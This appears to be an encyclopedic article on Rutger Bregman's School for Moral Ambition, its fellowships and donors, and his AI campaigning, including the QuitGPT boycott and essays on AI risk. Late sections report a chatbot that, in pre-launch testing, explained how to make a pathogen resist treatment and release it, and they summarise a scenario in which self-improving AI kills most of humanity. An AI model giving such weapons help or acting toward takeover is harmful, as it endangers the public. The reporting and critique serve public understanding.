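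1. Candidates spend about an hour and a half on a first application. One form covers the European food and tobacco programmes and the global tax programme, and the School may put a candidate in a different one from the one they wanted.
2. Those who get through record a video interview, complete a written test and talk to the programme managers, and sometimes to the organisations that might host them.
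3. Fellows train full-time for a month in advocacy and in the basics of their field.
4. They then work for six months at an NGO or think tank, often in Brussels, where they write policy papers, brief officials and build coalitions. A coach helps them with the change of career.
5. After that they have to find a job. Some stay with their hosts and some start their own organisations, but the School guarantees nothing.

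Fellows in Belgium receive €4,000 a month before tax, or €28,000 for the seven months. The School adjusts this amount for the cost of living in other countries. Fellows in Kenya, for example, receive $2,000 a month. Fellows in the American food fellowship, by contrast, first have to raise their own $70,000. A few people join the European food and tobacco programmes part-time, at their own expense. The next applications open in spring 2027.

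A Circle requires much less. Six to eight people meet without a teacher, using free slides and a guide from the School. One of them takes a short training course first, and members can take turns leading. The School describes the programme as eight sessions in one place and as three modules of three sessions in another. Each session lasts two to three hours and takes about as long to prepare for, so nine sessions, held two or three weeks apart, would take 36 to 54 hours over four to six months. Members help one another decide what to do next, which doesn't have to mean quitting their jobs.

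The School's newest programme tries to reach students before banks and consultancies do. Applications opened at Harvard in late October 2025, to coincide with those firms' recruitment season, and 121 students applied for 12 places. In September 2026, Bregman (2026) announced in *If you've lost faith in this generation, watch this five-minute video* that Princeton, Brown, Vanderbilt and Stanford would follow, also with 12 places each. Kyler Zhou, a Princeton student, had already started a chapter there after the School told him it had no capacity for a second campus, and more than 120 people signed up within days.

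Third-year students apply with a résumé and two short essays, and the School interviews some of them on campus. It then matches those it selects with host organisations, mostly in New York or Washington, for a ten-week summer placement with a $15,000 stipend. The School's *U.S. University Fellowships* lists Save the Children, the anti-pollution charity Pure Earth and the coconut-water company Vita Coco among the hosts.

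### What it has achieved

The School published its first measured results in December 2025 in *Two Years Ago, We Started a Movement. Here's Our Impact So Far* (2025), which covers January 2024 to the end of October 2025. The career fellowships had drawn 1,403 applicants, and 16 of the 22 fellows in the first cohort were still active in their new fields. Fellows rated the programme 6 out of 7, and host organisations rated the fellows 9.4 out of 10. More than 1,400 people had joined a Circle, and the wider community had over 20,000 members. By November 2026 the School had placed 92 fellows, and its *Moral Ambition Fellowships* gives the community's size as more than 25,000.

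Some individual careers are impressive. Erin Roman, an economist by background, became director of Smoke Free Partnership, a tobacco control group, in 2025. Joachim Verheyen testified before Moldova's parliament a few months into his fellowship, and the country then passed stricter tobacco laws. He and another former fellow, Alexandre Nedeltchev, later founded Impact Unfiltered, which campaigns for tighter European tobacco rules and now hosts fellows itself.

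The School collected all these figures itself, and without a comparison group they are weak evidence of what it caused. People who apply for a programme like this already want to change careers, and some would have done so without it. Others may have taken jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled. Moldova might have passed its law without Verheyen. The hosts rated people they had sometimes helped to choose.

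The retention figure is also less reliable than it looks. The first placements ended around 1 April 2025, so the School counted these fellows at most seven months later, and they make up fewer than a quarter of all the fellows it has placed since. Prospect reported in November 2024 that the first cohort had 24 people. If two of them dropped out early, the proportion still in the field falls from 73 to a still respectable 67 per cent.

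The School could run a better test without much difficulty. With so many applicants, it could follow the finalists it narrowly rejected and see how many were working on tobacco or food two years later. It says it judges the fellowships by the fellows' impact and continued contribution relative to cost. That is the right standard, but applying it requires knowing what would have happened without the fellowships.

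The School has been fairly open about what went wrong. It expected more people to change careers immediately and learned that pressure to "go all in" overwhelms people who are still looking for a direction, so it redesigned the Circles to offer smaller steps. It underestimated how much American job markets and funders differ from European ones, which is partly why it turned to universities in the United States. It also found that many campaigning organisations are short of money, so fellows can finish a good placement and find no job. This is a serious problem because a lack of talent may not be the main constraint in those fields.

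### Elitism and donors

Naidu objects to the School's whole design, arguing in CounterPunch that the School serves people who already have status and teaches them to feel righteous without giving up power. She had given the School a talk on systemic racism and followed it with a written critique. By her account, the School's leaders thanked her for the critique's tone, ignored its arguments and said they lacked the capacity to continue the conversation. She says that after she published, Bregman called her "unethical" on social media.

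The School answers the general charge of elitism by saying that it selects for skills instead of credentials and that anyone can join a Circle for free. It concedes that requiring fellows to have the right to work where they are placed excludes many talented people. But its student programme is deliberately elitist, as it is limited to five famous American universities. Bregman and his co-founders call themselves "the Robin Hoods of talent", which implies recruiting among the privileged. Whether that is a fault depends on whether these students would otherwise have used their advantages for something worse, and Bregman has a reasonable case that many would.

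Naidu and Jacobin both add that he avoids changing the system. That criticism is fairer to the book than to the School, whose fellows try to change laws. Some of the tax fellows, for example, may work to build support for a global wealth tax.

The dispute about donors began in spring 2025. In *He built a brand criticizing billionaires. Are billionaires now bankrolling his work?*, the journalist Tim Schwab described asking the School who funded it. Bregman's agent, Anne Strunk, referred him to a list that did not include the Gates Foundation. Schwab, who has written a book attacking Bill Gates's philanthropy, then found the foundation named in a separate document on the School's website. Bregman had been praising Gates's work on malaria in interviews without prominently mentioning the foundation's grant.

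Strunk answered that there was no hidden funding, that donors had no influence and that the School was redesigning its website to make the information easier to find. Gates Foundation's *The School for Moral Ambition* (2025) records a grant of $75,000 for general operating support, awarded in February 2025, only about 1.3 per cent of the $5.7 million that Schwab says the School had raised by then. Schwab was right that Bregman should have disclosed the grant. Schwab's suggestion that money might explain the praise is much weaker, because he also quotes Bregman praising Gates in 2019, long before the School existed.

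The School has since become more transparent. Its *how we are funded* page lists donors of €30,000 or more, including the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and the film-maker and Disney heiress Abigail Disney. The page also discloses that the School pays reduced rent on its New York office thanks to Galaxy Gives, the philanthropy of the crypto billionaire Mike Novogratz. Fifteen founding funders gave between €100,000 and €300,000 each, though the page names only 14.

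Those disclosures point to a possible conflict of interest that deserves more attention than the Gates grant. Under the School's agreements with large donors, funders have no influence over its strategy. But two founding funders, Heleen Dura-van Oord and Edmond Hilhorst, were also board members in May 2026. Both had invested in funds that hold sustainable protein companies, and the School's food fellows promote alternatives to meat. The School says that its managers choose the causes after independent research and that the board plays no part in the choice. That may well be true, and the School volunteered the information, but its claim would be more convincing if no donors on the board stood to gain from one of its programmes.

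### AI at the School

AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, has been a leading effective altruist cause for years. The School came to it late and has done little on it so far. The School's *The Moral Ambition Fellowships Explained* lists food and tobacco as the first two causes its research identified, and the School added tax for 2026. None of the 2026 career fellowships dealt with AI.

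The university programme included AI first. When the School described its Harvard pilot in December 2025, it listed "safe and ethical AI" among the problems students might work on, and Bregman named AI safety again when he announced the expansion in September 2026. By November the programme's page gave climate change, wealth inequality and global health as its examples, but the hosts included an organisation called AI Plan, so AI was one of many subjects a student could spend a summer on.

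By November 2026 the School also listed "AI in Europe" as a cause area, alongside tax, tobacco and food. In a short description, it said that AI capabilities were doubling every three months, without saying how anyone had measured this. It also said that the United States controlled 74 per cent of the world's computing power and Europe less than 7 per cent, and warned that whoever owns that power will write the rules for everyone else. The page still introduced its list of four causes as "the three we're starting with", and the School offered career fellowships only for the original three.

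The description is more about European dependence than dangerous systems, and the two problems require different work. More data centres in Europe would reduce the dependence without making any AI model safer. They would also cost billions, and a few dozen mid-career professionals in Brussels can do little about that. Those professionals could do more to influence how the EU writes and enforces its AI rules, where the School's experience with tobacco would be useful.

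## The Reith Lectures and campaigning on AI (2025 and 2026)

Bregman has said far more about AI than the School has. He first took the subject to a large audience in the Reith Lectures, which the BBC has broadcast since 1948. His four lectures, titled "Moral Revolution", aired weekly from 25 November 2025, and only the last dealt mainly with technology.

### The four lectures

In "A Time of Monsters", Bregman described today's leaders as immoral and unserious. Bella Caledonia's *What history teaches us about our future* (2025) quotes him as saying that it is "not the most capable who rise but the least scrupulous". He accused the right of corruption and the left of lacking the courage to respond, according to the Prindle Institute (2025), an American ethics centre. He also complained that rich countries had trained compliance officers and sustainability auditors instead of builders. AB magazine's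 *Historian Rutger Bregman says the brightest minds shouldn't waste their time* quotes him summarising this attitude as "Regulate before you innovate".

"How to Start a Moral Revolution" discussed people who had done better, mainly the campaigners against slavery and for women's suffrage and civil rights. In "A Conspiracy of Decency", Bregman looked for a plan that would work today. His model was the Fabian Society, a small group of British socialists founded in 1884, whom he credited with bringing about the welfare state. He contrasted them with Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, whose free-market movement also began small. Despite his earlier gibe about regulation, he called for fairer taxes and government regulation of technology.

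The historian Lawrence Goldman, in *Moral and Historical Confusion at the BBC*, praises the lecture on slavery for asking why the British came to see it as wrong, but he is scathing about the Fabians. Bregman had called the eight-hour day, votes for women and public education "utterly fringe" ideas before the Fabians took them up, but elementary schooling was already compulsory in 1880 and MPs had tried to give women the vote in 1867. (Goldman wrongly says that Tyneside engineers won an eight-hour day in 1871. They won a nine-hour day.) He adds that leading Fabians were keen eugenicists, and that Sidney and Beatrice Webb published an admiring book about Stalin's Soviet Union in 1935. This criticism is more damaging, because it is hard to hold the Fabians up as a moral example without mentioning these facts.

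Bregman recorded the last lecture, "Fighting for Humanity in the Age of the Machine", at Stanford University on 11 November. The Corporations and Society Initiative published a detailed summary, *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*. Bregman, a pastor's son who lost his faith at 18, built the lecture around five questions that religions try to answer: who we are, where we came from, where we are going, how we should live and what is sacred. For the first two, he drew on *Humankind*, including its claim that war began with farming. The scientist Jared Diamond once called farming the worst mistake in human history, and Bregman said AI might be the next one. He said companies were racing to build systems they barely understood and might not be able to control.

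Bregman was just as worried about what AI would do to people while it was still under control. *Tempering the power of the machine*, an extract printed in the *Otago Daily Times*, argues that social media captured our attention and that AI will go after our affection, through companions that tell us what we want to hear. He compares these companions to junk food. He also says that American teenagers spend 70 per cent less time hosting or attending parties than in 2003. Smartphones spread during those years, but that alone does not prove they caused the decline. The figure is also weak evidence about AI companions, which hardly existed for most of the period.

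Bregman's unfashionable model for how to live was the nineteenth-century temperance movement, in which women and workers who saw alcohol ruining families campaigned for higher taxes, stricter licensing and sometimes a complete ban. American campaigners won a constitutional ban in 1919, but the country repealed it in 1933, while taxes and licensing survived. Bregman warned Silicon Valley that it was "awakening a dragon" and predicted mass resistance to the AI arms race. He uses Prohibition partly as a threat, telling companies to accept moderate rules now if they want to avoid drastic ones later. He named love, friendship, nature and attention among the things he considers sacred.

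### The BBC cut and the book

In the first lecture, Bregman called Donald Trump "the most openly corrupt president in American history", a sentence that got more attention than the rest of the series. He had worked on the text with BBC editors for months and delivered it in front of 500 people at the BBC Radio Theatre in London. Less than 24 hours before the broadcast, the BBC told him it would remove the sentence.

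Trump had already threatened to sue the BBC over how its programme *Panorama* had edited one of his speeches, and the BBC's director-general had resigned over the affair. A spokesperson told The New Republic that the BBC had removed the sentence from Bregman's lecture "on legal advice" (*Trump Angrily Threatened to Sue BBC. Then Things Took a Darker Turn*). TheWrap's *Historian Flames BBC for Editing Out His ‘Corrupt’ Trump Comment* quotes a post in which Bregman called this self-censorship driven by fear and said that the lecture had been about exactly this kind of cowardice. In Dutch News' *Dutch writer Rutger Bregman says BBC censored lecture on Trump* (2025), he defends the sentence by citing a *New Yorker* investigation that found Trump and his family had made at least $3.5 billion from the presidency.

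Both explanations can be true, since part of a lawyer's job is to warn clients about legal risks. The fear was reasonable, as Trump sued the BBC over *Panorama* in a federal court in Florida three weeks later. But Bregman was giving an opinion about a head of state in his own name, and libel law usually protects such speech strongly. The BBC's short statement did not explain what the legal problem was. Cutting the sentence did not stop people from hearing about it, and The News Agents observed that the Reith Lectures had never had so much attention.

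A year later the sentence caused a second dispute. Bregman (2026) writes in *The BBC censored this sentence. Bloomsbury refused to print it* that Bloomsbury, his British publisher, declined after long deliberation to publish the lectures uncut, again for fear of Trump. This is his account alone, and Bloomsbury does not appear to have responded publicly. He moved to Pan Macmillan in Britain and Crown in the United States. The book, *Moral Revolution*, was open for pre-order by 30 November 2026. It has a new closing chapter, and the British edition has the disputed sentence on its cover.

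### The call to quit ChatGPT

By then Bregman had already tried to start some of the public resistance he had predicted. In March 2026 he urged Europeans to join QuitGPT, an American campaign that asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The *Guardian* published his article, and the *Irish Examiner* also ran it, under the title *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*.

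He made four main charges. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to Trump's political fund MAGA Inc. The immigration agency ICE had used a screening tool powered by ChatGPT in its recruitment. OpenAI had helped launch a $125 million political fund to stop American states from regulating AI. After its rival Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government punished Anthropic, and OpenAI signed a deal to take its place the same night.

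The last two reasons are the strongest, because they concern what the company did. Brockman's donation is a weaker reason to cancel, since he gave his own money. Bregman also overstated the contrast with Anthropic, which had agreed in December to let the government use its models for missile and cyber defence.

Bregman thinks boycotts work when they are narrow, with one target, and easy, with good alternatives. He thinks campaigns to leave Facebook failed because people would have lost their photos and friends, while a ChatGPT user can switch in ten seconds. He also thought OpenAI was fragile, with an expected loss of $14 billion for the year and a market share that had dropped from 69 to 45 per cent.

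His main example was Montgomery, Alabama, where Black residents boycotted the city's buses from 1955 to 1956 to protest segregation. The boycott had one target, but it was hard to sustain, because residents walked or shared cars for 381 days. They also made up most of the passengers, and segregation on the buses ended after a Supreme Court ruling. The 2023 boycott of Bud Light beer fits the theory much better, because drinkers only had to buy another brand. It hurt sales but didn't build anything like the civil rights movement.

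Some effective altruists were tempted to join the boycott because it required almost no sacrifice and even a 5 per cent chance of changing OpenAI might be worth the effort. One worry was a conflict of interest, because Coefficient Giving, which funds effective altruist groups and the School, has ties to Anthropic through its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in the company. There is no sign that this influenced Bregman, but he was asking people to leave OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and readers would have been better off knowing about the connection.

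The campaign soon claimed more than 1.2 million participants, a large number for a boycott but small compared with the hundreds of millions who use ChatGPT. The figure includes anyone who signed up, whether or not they had been paying, so it is a poor measure of how much money OpenAI lost. The boycott did not stop the company's research, and by November Bregman was citing OpenAI's mathematical results as evidence of how fast AI was advancing.

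### "An Inconvenient Truth About AI"

Later in 2026, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman accused his own side, the left, of AI denial. This is his disputed label for refusing to take AI's capabilities and risks seriously. The title comes from Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change. Bregman recalls how climate deniers moved from "it isn't warming" to "it isn't our fault" to "we can't afford to fix it". He argues that AI sceptics have changed their position in the same way, first calling language models "stochastic parrots" that only imitate, then saying that the models could not reason, then that no serious business used them, and finally that AI was a financial bubble.

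Bregman counters the first positions by listing what AI has done since, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His favourite evidence comes from METR, a research group that measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person.

| Year | Length of task, as Bregman gives it | Doubling time this implies since the year before |
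|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| 2023 | 4 minutes | 4.0 months |
| 2024 | 40 minutes | 3.6 months |
| 2025 | 6 hours | 3.8 months |
| Early 2026 | 12 hours | One doubling in less than a year |

Bregman concludes that capabilities double every three months, the figure the School also uses, but his own numbers give about 3.8 months. Capabilities would grow 16-fold in a year at the first rate and about ninefold at the second. In 2025, METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years, though it found that growth had recently sped up. Three months may be right for the newest models alone, but that trend would be based on very few models.

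METR also counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds about half the time, which Bregman doesn't mention. The tasks are mostly software work, and nobody has shown that AI's ability to run a school or care for a patient doubles at the same rate.

Still, he was right about the direction. In October OpenAI published more than 700 papers solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems only imitate.

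On whether AI is a bubble, Bregman points to Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's income scaled up to a year), which rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026. He also disputes a widely shared MIT study that reported a 95 per cent failure rate for AI projects in companies. By his reading, 80 per cent of the companies had never tried a pilot, so about a quarter of those that did succeeded within six months.

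These are good answers to people who say there is no demand, but they do not settle whether there is a bubble. That depends on whether profits will ever cover the cost of the data centres. Bregman replies that whether there is a bubble hardly matters, because the railway bubbles of the nineteenth century ruined investors but left the railways. Chips wear out and go out of date far sooner than railway lines, but the knowledge of how to build the models would survive a crash.

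### Biological weapons, hacking and the intelligence curse

The essay starts with biological risks. An AI company hired David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford, to test a chatbot before launch, and the chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and how to release it. In another study, ChatGPT scored higher than 94 per cent of PhD virologists on questions about laboratory work in their own field. Bregman also cites the Japanese cult that killed 12 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The cult had money and trained scientists, and had looked for Ebola in Africa without success. He thinks a chatbot could help such a group today.

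The case for concern is strong, but doing laboratory work is harder than answering questions about it. The cult also tried to make biological weapons and failed, even though it had scientists. A patient expert adviser might have corrected their mistakes, or they might have kept making them in the laboratory. Bregman's other case, an Indian doctor arrested while allegedly trying to extract ricin with advice from ChatGPT, is weaker evidence, because ricin does not spread from person to person and people knew how to extract it long before chatbots.

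On hacking, he cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in April 2026, which found that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could identify and exploit critical weaknesses in computer systems. Bregman is glad that Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of cyber-defenders, but says that "conscience is not a policy" and that there was no legislation. The claim about legislation is too sweeping. The EU's rules for the makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and he says himself later in the essay that Europe has been good at regulating AI. His point still holds in that Anthropic's decision was voluntary.

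He thinks power is the deepest risk, and here he borrows the "intelligence curse" from the researchers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. The argument goes like this:

1. Rulers once needed their subjects' taxes, labour and military service, and people used that need to bargain for rights.
2. In many countries that struck oil, rulers could live off the oil instead, so they had less reason to educate people or listen to them.
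3. If AI does most of the work and much of the fighting, its owners will not need other people either.
4. Citizens then lose the bargaining power that democracy depends on, even if AI replaces only part of what they do.

This argument is the most interesting part of the essay, and it does not depend on AI escaping human control. But the comparison with oil is imperfect. The Saudi state owns its oil, while private companies own most advanced AI, so governments would still have to tax somebody. People would also still have the vote when they lost their jobs. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that the strength of a country's institutions when the money arrives matters most. That gives citizens a reason to settle who owns and taxes AI while they still have bargaining power.

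### Remedies and the case against a moratorium

Bregman wants governments to hire many more AI experts, set up institutes like Britain's to test advanced models, and agree to treaties comparable to those on nuclear weapons. He also wants democracies to build AI infrastructure. Like the School, he worries that Europe has so little of the world's compute (the computing power used to train and run AI), and he calls for heavy investment in European data centres and faster permits. Europe already has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

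For the longer term he proposes "universal basic wealth", which would give every citizen an automatic stake in the productive infrastructure of their society. This goes further than the basic income he used to propose, and he now talks about a zero-hour working week instead of Keynes's fifteen-hour one. Universal basic wealth is a good response to the intelligence curse, since owners have a claim on profits even when nobody needs their labour. But Bregman does not explain how citizens would get their shares, and most of the AI companies are American, so the Dutch parliament can tax their Dutch earnings but cannot hand out their stock.

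He rejects a moratorium because he thinks it would not work. If California stops data centres, he argues, companies will build them in Texas, and if democracies stop, autocracies will take the lead. This is a good objection to one state or country stopping alone, but a poor one to an international halt, which his own proposals would make easier to achieve. A treaty needs some way of catching cheats, and the chip supply chain he describes offers one. A reader commented on the essay that if capabilities double every three months and laws take three years, his remedies may arrive too late. Slowing AI down would allow more time for them.

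The AI researcher Katja Grace makes the case for stopping AI in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), without addressing Bregman. Grace thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and sees little risk that humanity would stop AI and then fail to restart it for a very long time. This argument is persuasive if the chance of catastrophe is substantial, but it doesn't explain how to get China to agree.

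The politics also changed after Bregman's essay. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Goertzel doubts that anything will come of it. But a slowdown is harder to dismiss as a refusal to engage when the heads of competing companies are asking for one.

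### Is "AI denial" a fair name?

The comparison with climate change works for what AI can already do, but less well for predictions about its future. People can check whether a model solves a problem, just as they can read a thermometer, and some commentators have refused to look. Climate forecasts rest on well-understood physics and many independent measurements. METR's line is a trend in test results, and no comparable theory explains why it must continue. Forecasts of catastrophe also need assumptions about what goals AI systems will have and who will control them. A reader can accept every capability figure in the essay and still doubt those forecasts without denying any evidence.

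The label also covers people arguing about something else. In *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence*, published in the Belgian magazine *Apache*, Walraven (2026) makes an objection about priorities: talk of hypothetical risks distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Bregman concedes some of those harms, including biased training data and heavy energy use, but gives them one sentence.

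He returned to the subject on 11 November in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026). He is franker there about his own past, admitting that he used to agree with the sceptics and thought researchers worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent. Comparing track records changed his mind. The engineer Dan Luu had checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, had predicted in 2021 that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots and AI agents would browse the web by themselves.

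Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself until it kills most of humanity in 2030. Bregman says the world is now five months ahead of that scenario. He cites a METR investigation which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speedup. The share of Anthropic's AI research tasks led by its AI rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent by August.

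Those numbers are alarming, and they support the part of the scenario about faster research, but they cannot confirm its ending. Kokotajlo has earned trust as a forecaster of AI capabilities, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Bregman also helps his argument by comparing one of the best forecasters on one side with one of the worst on the other.

A video version tells viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety groups and talk to people. Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, finds this absurd. He asks why anyone would respond by phoning a senator if the world were going to end in a few years, and contrasts this with how anarchists took up arms against fascism in Spain. But those anarchists lost, and the British abolitionists whom Bregman admires won with petitions, boycotts and lobbying. The abolitionists also needed twenty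 years to get the slave trade banned, and by Bregman's account there is far less time to act on AI.
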